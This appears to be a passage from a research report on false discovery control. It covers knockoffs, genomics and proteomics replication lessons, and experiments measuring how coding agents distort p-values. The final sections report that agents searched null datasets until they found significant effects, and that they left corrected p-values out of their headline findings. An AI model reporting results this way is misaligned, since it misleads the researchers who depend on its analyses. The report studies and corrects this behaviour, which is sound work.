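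Analysts rarely know the joint distribution exactly. Barber, Candès and Samworth (2018), in *Robust inference with knockoffs*, measure the resulting error with a quantity KL_*j*. It is the logarithm of how much more probable the observed data are than the same data with variable *j* and its copy swapped. Perfect copies give a value of 0 for every variable. For any ε ≥ 0,

FDR ≤ *q*e^ε + P(KL_*j* > ε for at least one true null).

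At a target false discovery rate of 10%, an ε of 0.1 raises the first term of the bound to 11%, and an ε of 0.7 raises it to 20%. KL_*j* is a sum over observations, so a flaw that is harmless with a hundred patients can matter with a hundred thousand. The bound holds even for statistics designed to exploit the flaw, and ordinary statistics usually have a lower false discovery rate than the bound allows. Measurements from people whose outcomes are unknown can also help, because they provide information about the distribution of the variables.

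In simulations by Candès and colleagues, an estimated covariance matrix that was off by nearly 50% gave almost the same results as the true one. Getting the shape of the distribution wrong can do more harm. *Deep Knockoffs* (2018) tested copies that matched only the means and covariances of the original variables. These copies controlled the false discovery rate for simulated genetic data, but not for variables with frequent extreme values or variables that were usually zero. Copies from a neural network trained to match the whole distribution controlled it in both of those cases.

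Fan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotic FDR Control with Model-X Knockoffs*, proved that matching means and covariances can be enough to control the false discovery rate as samples grow, if the importance scores also depend only on these. On HIV drug-resistance data, where the variables are far from normally distributed, the false discovery rate was close to or below its 20% target in almost all cases. However, the failures in *Deep Knockoffs* occurred with 200 observations, and a large-sample result gives little assurance at that size.

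An agent can check its knockoff copies on its own data. It keeps the real variables, simulates an outcome that depends on only some of them, and runs the whole knockoff procedure. It knows which variables are true nulls, so it can count the false discoveries. It can also repeat the test many times. *Deep Knockoffs* recommends this check, which requires no real outcomes.

Agents that run experiments may not need to estimate the distribution, because they can choose it. *Where to Intervene* (Zhang and Cai, 2025) applies knockoffs to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. The program draws its actions from a known distribution, so the copies can be exact. In a simulated task with 54 action variables, only four of which mattered, a program that used knockoffs to select variables performed about as well as one that was given the correct four. A robotic laboratory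 that randomizes temperatures and concentrations could generate exact copies in the same way.

### Which AI-proposed hypotheses fit

Knockoffs suit features that an agent defines before it sees any outcomes. For example, an agent could define 300 yes-or-no features of clinical notes, such as whether a note mentions night sweats, and have a language model code every note for each feature without seeing the diagnosis. Each feature is then a column of data, and the method can make a synthetic copy of it.

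The list of variables must be fixed in advance, because each null hypothesis depends on which other variables are on it. Suppose smoking raises both the level of a protein and the risk of a disease, but the protein has no effect on the disease. If smoking isn't on the list, the protein carries information about the disease, and knockoffs can correctly report the protein even though lowering it would not prevent the disease. If the agent adds an accurate measure of smoking, the protein becomes a true null.

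A free-text mechanism, such as "dying cells release this protein", isn't a column of data, so the agent can't make a knockoff of it. The agent could test whether a marker of cell death carries information about the disease, but a positive result wouldn't establish that dying cells release the protein.

The coin-flip argument fails when features are chosen using the outcome. Suppose an agent generates 1,000 independent features unrelated to a disease, keeps the 50 most strongly associated with it in the data, and then builds copies of those 50. Each has a p-value of about 0.05 or less, so only about one will score lower than its copy. The estimated false share is roughly 2/49, or 4%, so at the 10% level the method reports nearly all 50 features, though all are false. Building copies of all 1,000 features before the selection would prevent this, as would testing the 50 on new patients.

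Systems that use language models to create features often select those features by outcome. *LLMs as Feature Engineers for Text-and-Tabular Prediction* (2026) describes a system that repeatedly adds whichever feature most improves its predictions.

No published study appears to have used knockoffs to test features proposed by a language model. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) screens such features for reliability, partly by their signal-to-noise ratio, but this doesn't limit the false discovery rate. *SeqMaestro* (2026), a system that finds features in genetic sequences, can ask a language model how interesting each feature would be if it were real. It mixes in features fitted to shuffled labels to check whether the ratings separate signal from noise. Unlike knockoffs, these controls don't preserve each feature's correlations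 with the others.

### Testing features inside a language model

The closest application tests features found inside a language model. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope each feature matches a recognizable concept, but with thousands of features, some will match any given concept by chance. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, used model-X knockoffs to test which features carry information about whether a film review is positive.

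The study used Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters, and 4,096 labelled sentences from film reviews. One layer of the model had 32,768 features. Enkhbayar kept the 512 with the highest average activity, which didn't bias the test because he chose them without using the labels. He generated copies as if the features were normally distributed, fitted a logistic regression to all 1,024 features and copies, and applied the knockoff+ threshold at the 10% level. The method selected 129 features, about 25% of those tested. Selecting that many at the 10% level means that at most 11 copies beat their originals by the threshold margin or more.

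The 10% guarantee is doubtful here because the features are not normally distributed. Sparse autoencoder features are often exactly zero, and one of the three highest-ranked features was active on only 5% of the sentences. *Deep Knockoffs* found that copies matching only means and covariances can fail for such variables. Enkhbayar also used a single random set of copies and did not report a test with simulated outcomes, which could have shown whether the copies were good enough.

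As further evidence, Enkhbayar reports that the selected features' average knockoff statistic was 5.4 times the average absolute value of the others. But he selected those features because their statistics were large. Even normally distributed noise would give a ratio of about 2 if the top quarter were compared with the rest.

He also concludes that the other 75% of the features are noise, which doesn't follow. The test may have lacked the power to detect some of them, and if two features carry the same information, each is a true null given the other. He is also wrong to suggest that strongly negative statistics identify "misleading" features, because half of all true nulls should have negative statistics by chance.

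## What high-throughput biology learned about false discoveries

Since the 1990s, biologists have routinely screened thousands of genes, genetic variants or proteins in one experiment. They controlled the false discovery rate and used strict significance thresholds, yet still published many false findings. Often the p-values were already invalid when researchers corrected them for the number of tests.

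### Gene-expression arrays

A gene-expression array measures how active thousands of genes are in a tissue sample. Early studies used few samples, and researchers often reported every gene whose activity changed by more than a chosen factor. Tusher, Tibshirani and Chu (2001), in *Significance analysis of microarrays applied to the ionizing radiation response*, estimated how many such findings were false. They measured about 6,800 genes on eight arrays, half of them from irradiated cells. They rearranged the "irradiated" labels among the arrays and counted how many genes still passed. By this estimate, the lists from two conventional rules were 60% and 84% false. Their own method compared each gene's change with its variation between arrays and found 34 genes, with an estimated false discovery rate of 12%. Reporting a false discovery rate soon became standard in the field.

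Controlling that rate doesn't protect against *batch effects*, differences caused by when or how a laboratory processed its samples. In 2007, Spielman and colleagues reported that about a quarter of some 4,200 genes differed in activity between people of European and Asian ancestry. Akey and colleagues replied that most of the European samples had been processed in earlier years than the Asian ones. Any drift in equipment or chemicals would have changed the readings for many genes, and the data couldn't separate this from an effect of ancestry. More samples processed the same way would have made the p-values smaller without solving this problem. Laboratories now try to spread each group evenly over the batches. Statistical adjustment afterwards can also help, but not if the groups and batches coincide.

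Researchers found other errors only when they tried to repeat published analyses. In 2009, Ioannidis and colleagues tried to reproduce results from 18 array studies published in Nature Genetics. They reproduced two, partly reproduced six and failed with ten, mainly because data were unavailable. That year, the statisticians Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes reconstructed analyses that Duke University researchers had said could predict which chemotherapy would help a patient. They found gene lists shifted by one row and samples with their "sensitive" and "resistant" labels swapped. Duke was already using such predictions to choose treatments in clinical trials, and it later stopped the trials. By 2009, many journals had for several years required authors to deposit their array data, but this had only partly solved the problem.

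### Genetic associations that failed to replicate

Until the mid-2000s, geneticists usually picked a gene that seemed relevant to a disease and compared its variants in patients and healthy people. *A comprehensive review of genetic association studies* (2002) found 166 associations that researchers had studied at least three times. Only six held up consistently. For well over half of the other 160, at least one later study had found the association again, so a single confirmation meant little. If an association doesn't exist, ten follow-up studies at the 5% level still have a 40% chance of "confirming" it at least once. *Replication validity of genetic association studies* (2001), which combined 370 studies of 36 associations, also found significant disagreement between studies of the same association.

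Psychiatric researchers kept studying candidate genes for much longer. Between 2000 and 2009, their studies of how these genes interact with life events had a median of 345 participants. The studies reported significant results for 96% of new claims but only 27% of replication attempts. Later data from the whole genome showed that these samples were far too small. The variant with the strongest evidence for a link to depression has such a small effect that a study needs about 34,100 people to detect it with 80% power, even at the lenient 5% significance level.

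Geneticists eventually tested the 18 most-studied depression genes in samples of 62,138 to 443,264 people. As a group, the genes were no more strongly associated with depression than other genes. Of the 16 individual variants tested, one had a tiny effect that passed a lenient threshold, and none interacted with trauma or hardship. Simulations showed that samples of this size would almost certainly have revealed effects large enough for a study of 1,000 people to detect, even if half of the diagnoses had been decided by coin toss. This counters the argument, made by defenders of the candidate genes, that large studies diagnose depression too crudely.

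Geneticists solved much of this problem by testing the whole genome and correcting for every test. People inherit neighbouring variants together, which limits the number of independent tests. *The Framingham Heart Study 100K SNP genome-wide association study resource* calculates this number for people of European descent. Each stretch of 500,000 DNA letters is equivalent to about 150 independent tests, and the genome has about 6,000 such stretches, for a total of roughly 900,000. Rounding this to a million and dividing 0.05 by it gives 5×10⁻⁸, a threshold that *Genome-Wide Association Studies of Hypertension* credits to the geneticists Risch and Merikangas.

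Dudbridge and Gusnanto (2008), in *Estimation of significance thresholds for genomewide association scans*, checked this figure on real British genotypes. They used permutations to find the p-value threshold that gives a 5% chance of at least one false positive, repeated this with more and more variants, and extrapolated to an infinitely dense set. This gave a threshold of about 7.2×10⁻⁸, close to the conventional value.

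A similar threshold follows from the base rates discussed at the start of this report. *Rejection odds and rejection ratios* recounts how the Wellcome Trust Case Control Consortium chose its threshold in 2007. The consortium assumed odds of 1 to 100,000 that a variant affects the disease, power of 0.5, and a goal of ten true findings for every false one. This gives

α = 0.5 × (1/100,000) / 10 = 5×10⁻⁷.

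The consortium reported 21 associations, and later studies have replicated virtually all of them. The 5×10⁻⁸ threshold adopted later is even stricter and misses some real effects. *Revisiting the genome-wide significance threshold for common variant GWAS* (Chen, Boehnke and colleagues, 2021) tested a relaxed threshold of 5×10⁻⁷ in simulations. Of the extra findings it produced, 18% were false in studies of about 20,000 people and 8% in studies of more than 120,000.

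The field also began to demand replication in an independent sample before accepting an association. *Replicating genotype–phenotype associations* (2007), by a working group of two US research institutes, proposed criteria for what should count as replication. According to a presentation by NHGRI, the US genome research institute and one of the two, the criteria include the same variant or one perfectly correlated with it, an effect in the same direction, and a very similar population. Under a looser definition, a researcher could test many variants in the same gene until one had a small p-value by chance, and call that a replication.

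### The winner's curse

Even a real association tends to look stronger in the study that discovers it, because an estimate is more likely to pass a strict threshold if chance has pushed it upward. Geneticists call this the *winner's curse*. Suppose a variant's test statistic averages 3 across studies but must reach 5.45 to pass the threshold of p < 5×10⁻⁸. In the rare studies that detect the variant, the statistic averages about 5.8, so the effect looks almost twice as large as it is. If a team uses this estimate to plan a replication with 80% power, the true power will be about 31%.

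Palmer and Pe'er (2017), in *Statistical correction of the Winner's Curse explains replication variability*, measured how the winner's curse affected replication in 100 papers on traits such as height. The original effect sizes implied that 1,498 of the 1,652 associations should reach p ≤ 0.05 in the replication samples, but only 793 did. Correcting for the winner's curse lowered the prediction to 888, which was still too high. Some papers had tried to replicate findings in people of different ancestry, and many had overstated how many people contributed data on each variant. In the 39 papers without these problems, the corrected prediction was that 458 of 707 associations would replicate, and 457 did.

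This near-perfect match suggests that the threshold had kept out most false findings, and that the failures to replicate came mainly from low power. However, Palmer and Pe'er had to exclude most of the 332 papers they started with, often because the papers reported too little data to check. Zou, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Accurate modeling of replication rates in genome-wide association studies*, found that the winner's curse often doesn't fully explain failed replications, and their model adds a term for differences between studies. Forde, Hemani and Ferguson (2023), in *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse*, describe several corrections for inflated estimates that need only published summary statistics.

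A failed replication is weak evidence against a finding unless the second study had enough power to detect it. The team that tested the depression genes also tried to replicate 16 associations from a genome-wide study. Only three replicated, but the median power was 14%, and the team had calculated that between two and seven should replicate if all 16 were real.

### Decoys and entrapment in proteomics

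To identify the proteins in a sample, laboratories cut them into short pieces called peptides and record a spectrum for each with a mass spectrometer. Software then looks for each spectrum's best match in a database of known sequences. A spectrum can have a best match even if its peptide isn't in the database, so many matches are wrong, and nobody has a formula for how well wrong matches score.

Instead of a formula, the software uses negative controls. It adds shuffled or reversed sequences, called *decoys*, to the database. If a wrong match is at least as likely to land on a decoy as on a real sequence, the number of decoys above a cutoff indicates how many of the real sequences above it are wrong. The software sorts all matches by score and chooses the longest list for which

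(decoys + 1) / real sequences ≤ α.

With 20 decoys and 2,100 real sequences, the ratio is 21/2,100, or 1%. The knockoff+ threshold uses the same rule, which controls the false discovery rate if the wrong matches are also independent of one another.

Machine learning can undermine this control. *Disc-Hub*, a software package for comparing such methods, describes a typical workflow that trains a classifier to tell real sequences from decoys, then uses the same decoys to estimate the error rate. If the classifier learns to recognize particular decoys, it lowers their scores without lowering the scores of wrong matches to real sequences. Too few decoys then remain on the list, so the estimated error rate is lower than the true one.

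An *entrapment* experiment can reveal this. The tester adds further false sequences to the database, for example from a plant when the sample is human, and doesn't tell the software which ones they are. Any entrapment sequence that the software reports is a planted null that got through. Wen, Freestone and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of false discovery rate control in tandem mass spectrometry analysis*, worked out what such counts can prove. If the software reports *N*_E entrapment sequences and *N*_T original ones, the false share of the combined list is at least

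*N*_E / (*N*_T + *N*_E),

because all the entrapment sequences are false. Some of the original ones will be false too. If the entrapment database is *r* times as large as the original, a cautious estimate of the total false share is

*N*_E(1 + 1/*r*) / (*N*_T + *N*_E).

Suppose the two databases are the same size, and 70 of 10,000 reported peptides are entrapment sequences. The share of false discoveries is then probably between 0.7% and 1.4%, so the experiment can't show whether the software met a 1% target. Wen and colleagues also developed a tighter upper estimate by pairing each original peptide with its shuffled version.

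In a review of 17 published entrapment analyses, only three were judged valid. A common mistake was to use a lower bound on the false discovery rate as evidence that the software controlled that rate, when a lower bound can only show that it didn't.

Wen and colleagues then tested the software. Four established programs for an older type of experiment appeared to meet their targets, even though three of them use machine learning to rescore matches. Three programs for *data-independent acquisition* did worse. This newer method breaks up many peptides at once, so the spectra it records overlap. The table shows the estimated range of the false share in three of the ten datasets when the software's target was 1%.

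| Dataset | Program | Peptides | Proteins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeast | DIA-NN | 0.6–1.0% | 1.2–1.4% |
| Yeast | EncyclopeDIA | 0.4–0.8% | 4.3–5.2% |
| Yeast | Spectronaut | 0.8–1.5% | 1.3–1.6% |
| Human cells | DIA-NN | 0.9–1.7% | 2.1–2.6% |
| Human cells | EncyclopeDIA | 0.7–1.2% | 6.7–9.1% |
| Human cells | Spectronaut | 0.7–1.3% | 2.0–3.0% |
| Single cells | DIA-NN | 2.3–4.7% | 2.0–3.5% |
| Single cells | Spectronaut | 3.8–7.6% | 3.0–5.6% |

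False discoveries are harder to control for proteins than for peptides because many correct peptides match the same proteins, while wrong ones tend to match different proteins. If 9,900 correct peptides come from 2,000 proteins and 100 wrong ones point to 100 others, a peptide list that is 1% false becomes a protein list that is almost 5% false. The programs corrected for this separately, but the correction usually fell short.

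Missing a 1% target by one or two percentage points can substantially increase the number of reported discoveries. On the single-cell data, DIA-NN reported up to 48% more discoveries than it would have at a true 1%. Laboratories often choose software by the number of discoveries it reports, so a program with poor error control has an advantage.

Some researchers consider entrapment circular because it uses shuffled sequences to test software that itself relies on shuffled decoys. Wen and colleagues reply that the lower bound requires only that the entrapment sequences are absent from the sample. For the worst results in the table, the lower bound alone exceeds 1%.

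Multi-stage searches cause a more serious problem. Yi and Fu (2026), in *Fusion Entrapment Enables Unbiased Assessment of False Discovery Rate Control*, consider software that first discards unlikely proteins and then searches the rest. The first stage may discard a disproportionate number of decoys and entrapment sequences. The few left then represent the remaining errors poorly, so both the software's estimate and the outside check can be wrong.

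Software that trains on its own findings needs to be checked over several rounds because early errors could reinforce themselves. *AlphaDIA enables DIA transfer learning for feature-free proteomics* describes a check in which the developers retrained the model on everything it had identified in human samples, including false matches to plant proteins, and counted the plant matches again after each new search.

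### Single cells that are not independent

Newer instruments measure gene activity in thousands of individual cells from each animal. Researchers who compared treated and untreated mice often treated every cell as an independent sample, an error statisticians call *pseudoreplication*. Cells from one mouse resemble one another because they share its genes, its history and the day of its dissection.

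If a share ρ of the variation in a gene's activity is between mice, and each mouse contributes *n* cells, the variance of a group's average is larger than the test assumes by a factor of

1 + (*n* − 1)ρ.

With ρ at 1% and 500 cells per mouse, the factor is about 6. A test at the 5% level then gives false positives for 42% of the genes that the treatment doesn't affect. With 5,000 cells per mouse, that rises to 78%. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure can't correct this, because the p-values themselves are invalid.

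Squair and colleagues showed in *Confronting false discoveries in single-cell differential expression* (2021) that the most widely used methods can report hundreds of genes as differing between groups when there is no biological difference. The usual remedy is to add up the gene counts across the cells from each animal or person, then compare those totals between groups. Murphy, Fancy and Skene (2023) did this with brain tissue data from 48 people in *Avoiding false discoveries in single-cell RNA-seq by revisiting the first Alzheimer's disease dataset*. They found 549 times fewer genes than the original analysis, though they had also applied stricter quality checks. The remedy restores valid p-values, but a study with three mice per group then has only three values per group for each gene, so it will miss many real effects.

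A second error, which statisticians call *double dipping*, arises when researchers sort cells into types by their gene activity, then use the same data to test which genes differ between the types. The sorting itself creates differences. If 100 identical cells have readings for one gene that vary only by chance, and researchers split them into the 50 highest and the 50 lowest, a standard test comparing the halves typically gives a p-value below 10⁻²⁰.

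Splitting the cells into two sets, one for sorting and one for testing, doesn't solve the problem, because the analyst still has to assign the test cells to types using the same genes that are being tested. In *Inference after latent variable estimation for single-cell RNA sequencing data*, Neufeld and colleagues (2022) instead split the data within each cell, randomly dividing the molecules counted for each gene into two parts. They sort the cells using one part and test using the other. The parts are independent if the counts follow a Poisson distribution, but real counts often vary more than that, in which case some double dipping remains.

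*Keeping generative artificial intelligence reliable in omics biology* (Burger, 2026) proposes artificial null data as another solution. An analyst could simulate cells of a single type, sort and test them in the same way as the real cells, and see how large the differences between groups become when no real differences exist.

### Predicted traits and generated patients

Large health databases often contain genetic data for every participant but lack expensive measurements for most of them. Researchers increasingly fill the gaps with machine-learning predictions and look for genetic variants associated with the predicted trait. In *Valid inference for machine learning-assisted genome-wide association studies*, Miao, Wu and colleagues examined how this affects the results.

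The team, at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, used 408,325 people whose diabetes status was known. They trained a model on a quarter of them, hid the diagnoses of the rest, and searched for genetic variants associated with the predicted risk. Of the associations they found, 81% missed the significance threshold of 5×10⁻⁸ when the team used everyone's real diagnoses. That figure overstates the problem, because a real association can miss such a strict threshold for lack of statistical power. But 17% didn't even reach p ≤ 0.05 in the same direction, and 16% failed that test in a separate study of about 900,000 people.

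The model relied heavily on HbA1c, a blood test that reflects blood sugar but also depends on how long red blood cells live, so variants that affect red blood cells looked like diabetes variants. The usual checks didn't reveal this. The predictions were about as accurate as those in published studies, and the genetic influences on predicted and actual diabetes had a genome-wide correlation of 0.99. *Causal Considerations Can Determine the Utility of Machine Learning Assisted GWAS* (Mukherjee et al., 2025) explains that overall accuracy is a poor guide because it doesn't distinguish between the genetic and environmental parts of a trait.

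Simpler substitutes can also mislead. Cushman (2024), in *UW–Madison researchers find persistent problems with AI-assisted genomic studies*, reports the Wisconsin team's finding that using a parent's Alzheimer's disease in place of a participant's own diagnosis, as some researchers had done, can produce a misleading genetic link between Alzheimer's risk and higher cognitive ability.

To correct for this, the Wisconsin team also makes predictions for the people with real measurements. For each variant, the method estimates the prediction error as the difference between the variant's association with the real trait and its association with the predicted one, then subtracts that error. In the diabetes test, it found 13 associations, compared with 6 from the measured quarter alone, and all 13 were confirmed in the full data.

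The gain has a limit, however. If *N* people have real measurements and the predictions have a correlation of *r* with the real trait, adding any number of predictions is worth at most

*N* / (1 − *r*²)

real measurements. With *r* = 0.6, that is 1.56*N*. An agent with 1,000 measured patients and a million predicted ones would have the statistical power of about 1,560 patients.

Generative models can even produce entire artificial patients. In the conference abstract *How to boost omics biology research using generative artificial intelligence tools* (2026), Burger compares undetected hallucinations with Type I errors. To help decide when generated data is safe to use, he ranks its uses by how easily a hallucination could become a false biological discovery. The main distinction, according to Öz in *Generative AI Could 'Invent' Biological Discoveries That Don't Exist* (2026), is whether the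 output is an idea that an experiment will test or researchers use it directly as evidence. Testing a hallucinated drug candidate wastes some laboratory time, but a hallucinated measurement can support a false conclusion.

When generated data is used as evidence, Burger prefers uses in which errors would hide real effects rather than create false ones. CEA's *Anticipating hallucinated scientific discoveries in biology* (2026), published by the research organization that runs Irig, illustrates this with a study that compares patients and healthy people. Generating extra patients is very risky, because any hallucinated feature would look like part of the disease. Generating extra healthy controls is safer, because hallucinations should make the control group more varied, and differences would then be harder to detect. Models also have many more records of healthy people to learn from.

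The argument depends on the hallucinations adding variety without shifting the average. Burger mentions the risk of bias but considers it a general problem with data. But a generator trained on samples from other laboratories could easily reproduce their batch effects, and differences between the laboratories would then look like differences between patients and controls. A generator that produces too many typical people would also make the control group less varied, which increases false discoveries.

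Generated controls can also lead to pseudoreplication. Suppose a study compares 50 patients with 1,000 controls from a generator trained on 50 real people. The average of the generated controls includes the sampling error of those 50 people, but an ordinary test is calculated as if the controls were 1,000 independent people. At the 5% level, the test would show a nonexistent difference about 16% of the time. Training the generator on many more real controls would lower that rate.

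Burger's article is an opinion piece and doesn't test the proposal. The comparison with Type I errors helps rank the uses of generated data, but it can't provide an error rate, because nobody knows how often a generator produces undetected hallucinations.

### Which lessons carry over to AI agents

Replication in an independent sample works for AI agents because it doesn't depend on how the agent arrived at a claim. If an agent searches freely and then fixes 20 claims before it sees new data, it needs to correct for only 20 tests, even if nobody knows how many hypotheses it tried earlier. Each claim must specify the variables, the direction of the effect and the population, as the geneticists' criteria required. Because of the winner's curse, the agent should also plan for a smaller effect than it first found.

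Entrapment can also be used on AI agents, since it tests a whole system without requiring knowledge of how it works. A tester could mix datasets with shuffled outcomes among the real ones and count how often the agent reports a discovery in the shuffled ones. The agent must not be able to recognize the shuffled datasets, and the tester must check that they aren't dropping out at an early stage, as in Yi and Fu's multi-stage searches. Shuffling can't detect false discoveries caused by batch effects, because it removes the link between the batches and the outcome.

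Recognizing pseudoreplication, batch effects and predicted outcomes requires knowing how people collected the data. An agent that receives a table of 50,000 cells can't tell how many mice they came from unless the table includes that information. The laboratory can prevent many of these problems by labelling each row with its animal, its processing date, and whether each value is measured or predicted.

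The genome-wide threshold of 5×10⁻⁸ doesn't suit AI-generated hypotheses, because it relies on a fixed set of hypotheses. Common variants amount to about a million independent tests however densely researchers measure them, so everyone can use the same threshold without knowing what others have tested. Even in genetics, the threshold corrects only for the tests on a single trait, so an agent that scans 1,000 traits with no genetic influences should expect about 50 false associations.

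Outside genetics, an agent can keep inventing combinations to test. With 1,000 variables there are 499,500 pairs, and testing each pair for ten outcomes in 20 subgroups makes about 100 million tests. Correcting for all of them would lower the threshold to 5×10⁻¹⁰, but the agent would need only about a quarter more data than at 5×10⁻⁸ to detect the same effect with 80% power. However, the agent would have to commit to this list in advance. Once it starts inventing variables or changing the analysis in response to the data, nobody can say how many tests to correct for.

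Decoys also need a fixed list, such as the sequences in a protein database. Like knockoffs, they don't work for mechanisms described in free text.

Replication also becomes harder as searches multiply. Geneticists could recruit new participants to check a handful of associations. But many agents will search the same few public datasets, as people who mass-produce papers from public health data already do, and an agent can't independently test its findings on a dataset it has already explored.

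## Experiments on agents that search the data before testing

*Selective inference* means testing a hypothesis on the same data that suggested it, while accounting for how the agent chose it. Recent experiments have measured how much agents distort their p-values by searching the data first. Agents that train machine-learning models also reuse data constantly, but experiments found that this did much less harm.

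### Choosing a group after seeing the results

In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) give the example of an agent asked how a higher minimum wage affected employment. The agent looks at teenagers and adults, then reports the group with the larger effect. Suppose there was no effect in either group, and the two tests are independent and equally precise. The agent picks the teenagers only if their p-value is the smaller one, so when that p-value is *p*, it picks them with probability 1 − *p*. Among the datasets where it reports on teenagers,

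P(*p* ≤ *u* | the agent picks teenagers) = 2*u* − *u*².

For *u* = 0.05 this is 9.75%, almost twice the intended error rate.

If the agent could only have reported one of these two groups, doubling the p-value would correct for the choice. But if neither group had looked interesting, the agent might have tried part-time workers, or left out restaurants that had closed. The analyses it would have run on different data also belong to the family of hypotheses, and nobody can list them all. The number of tests in the agent's log itself depends on the data, so adjusting for that number can't correct the p-value.

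Selective inference instead requires that, whenever the null hypothesis of an analysis *q* is true,

P(*p* ≤ α | the agent selects *q*) ≤ α.

In the example, replacing *p* with 2*p* − *p*² achieves this exactly. But nobody has a formula for how a language model selects an analysis, so researchers have to estimate the correction.

### Significant results from data without effects

Gunsilius and colleagues simulated 100 randomized trials of an employment programme, each with 2,000 participants. The programme had no effect on any of the nine outcomes, which were recorded at 6 and 12 months. The researchers gave the data to coding agents and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding" to motivate the team's next study. In the prompt, they encouraged the agents to compare outcomes and groups of participants, but also told them to discuss the exploratory nature of the finding.

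GPT-6-Luna reported a significant effect in 98% of its usable reports, GPT-6.1-Sol in 88%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 74% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 54%. Nine outcomes at two dates give 18 main tests. If these were independent, at least one would be significant about 60% of the time. The highest rates therefore require a wider search, for example through subgroups.

The distortion came from choosing the analysis and testing it on the same data, not from the agents' code. In a related simulation, Gunsilius and colleagues took the programs that GPT-6-Luna had written and ran them on thousands of new datasets that contained no effects. The programs gave false positives about 4 to 6% of the time, as a valid test should.

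### Replaying the agent

Researchers can't erase a human analyst's memory and ask for a fresh analysis, but they can do this with an agent. Gunsilius and colleagues use this to measure how much the agent's choice depends on the result:

1. The agent analyses the full dataset and reports a p-value, *p*, with the code for its chosen analysis.
2. The researchers draw random subsamples of the data and run this code on each. They separate the favourable subsamples, where the p-value is at most *p*, from the rest.
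3. Fresh agents with the original instructions analyse subsamples from both groups, and the researchers record how often they choose the same analysis.

Let *a*₁ be the share of favourable subsamples on which a fresh agent chooses the same analysis, and *a*₀ the share of the other subsamples on which it does. Bayes' rule then gives the corrected p-value,

*p*_corrected = *pa*₁ / [*pa*₁ + (1 − *p*)*a*₀].

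Dividing this by *p* gives the *selection multiplier*, λ. It equals how often the agent chooses the analysis when the result is at least this favourable, divided by how often it chooses the analysis overall. If the result doesn't influence the choice, *a*₁ equals *a*₀, λ is 1 and the p-value stays the same. In the example with teenagers and adults, λ is 2 − *p*.

The subsamples must look like real datasets, because an agent can react to anything it reads. The usual bootstrap draws rows with replacement, which creates duplicates that an agent might notice, so the researchers drew each row at most once. They also updated the sample size in the documentation to match the subsample, because agents in early trials had spent time trying to explain the difference.

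The table shows how often a nonexistent effect was still significant after the correction. A result counted as significant only if the upper 95% confidence limit of its corrected p-value was below 0.05. For the trials with real data, the researchers took the records of three published studies and assigned a fake treatment at random.

| Data | Significant before correction | Significant after correction |
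|---|---|---|
| Simulated employment trials | 98% | 5.1% |
| Workplace wellness trial | 100% | 8.8% |
| Financial information for mothers | 97% | 0% |
| Survey of consumers | 94% | 8.8% |

Each of the real studies supplied only 34 datasets, so 8.8% is three false findings. Over all three studies, the rate was 5.9%.

On the simulated trials, agents chose the original analysis again on 10% of the favourable subsamples but only 0.3% of the others. The typical multiplier was 19, which would turn a p-value of 0.01 into 0.19. For 19 of the 99 usable analyses, no fresh agent chose the original analysis. In those cases, the method can't estimate a correction, so it treats the result as not significant, which contributes to the low error rate.

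The corrected test also misses some real effects. When the programme raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, a test planned in advance detected the increase in 79% of datasets, while the corrected test found an effect in 49%. With an increase of 9.6 points, the figures were 99% and 88%.

### Two published studies

Gunsilius and colleagues also applied the method to data from a 1994 study by the economists David Card and Alan Krueger. The study compared employment at fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and neighbouring Pennsylvania before and after New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour. Gunsilius's team asked GPT-6-Luna to choose the "most statistically compelling finding" among the analyses it could justify.

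The agent found that the increase had added about three employees per restaurant, with a p-value of 0.025. Fresh agents chose the same analysis on 12.6% of the favourable subsamples and 7.2% of the others, which gives

0.025 × 0.126 / (0.025 × 0.126 + 0.975 × 0.072) ≈ 0.043.

The multiplier is 1.72. The corrected p-value is still below 0.05, but its upper confidence limit is 0.052, so the finding narrowly fails the test.

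Much of the selection came from the definition of employment. An agent could count all employees, leave out managers, or treat part-time workers as fractions of full-time ones. The agents chose a definition at least twice as often when it gave the most significant result. Two stronger models reviewed the analyses and judged more than 98% of them methodologically sound, so a reviewer who checks one analysis at a time probably won't notice this kind of selection.

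The other application used surveys of 154,921 people in 46 countries to test whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. GPT-6-Luna tested six outcomes and led with support for the unemployed because it had "the clearest negative estimate". In its log, the model had described the comparison of outcomes as a "breadth check". The estimated multiplier of 2.42 raised the p-value from 0.012 to 0.030, and the finding stayed significant at the multiplier's upper confidence limit.

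### The agents' own corrections

Agents often correct for multiple tests without being told to. The table shows what they did in the simulated trials when they reported a significant effect.

| Agent | Tests counted (median) | Corrected the main finding | Gave the corrected p-value at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 90 | 58% | 7% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 312 | 100% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 342 | 100% | 7% |
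| Claude Opus 5.5 | 378 | 96% | 10% |

The agents never returned the corrected p-value for their findings. A person who reads only the first paragraph, or software that collects the p-values, would usually miss the correction.

The corrections were also unreliable. On the restaurant data, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 tests, and correcting for them raised the p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. Fresh copies of the agent that analysed subsamples counted anywhere from 6 to 194 tests. They reported 129 different analyses in total, and correcting for all of those would raise the p-value to 1. The list of 26 was therefore too short for the correction to guarantee anything, even though the finding was no longer significant after it. The replay method gave a p-value of 0.053.

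Correcting for too many tests can hide real effects. GPT-6.1-Sol reported the same analysis in all 49 simulated trials with a real effect on employment. It corrected for 18 tests in 40 of the trials and made no correction in the other nine. The effect remained significant in 30 trials under the agent's approach, compared with 39 when Gunsilius and colleagues corrected only for how the agent selected that analysis.

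### Assumptions and cost of the replay method

The method works only if the agent has a reasonable chance of choosing the same analysis again. A request such as "find me something interesting" can lead to a different analysis every time, which leaves too few matches to estimate the correction. The method also relies on the agent to write correct code, describe its analysis accurately and recognize when two analyses match.

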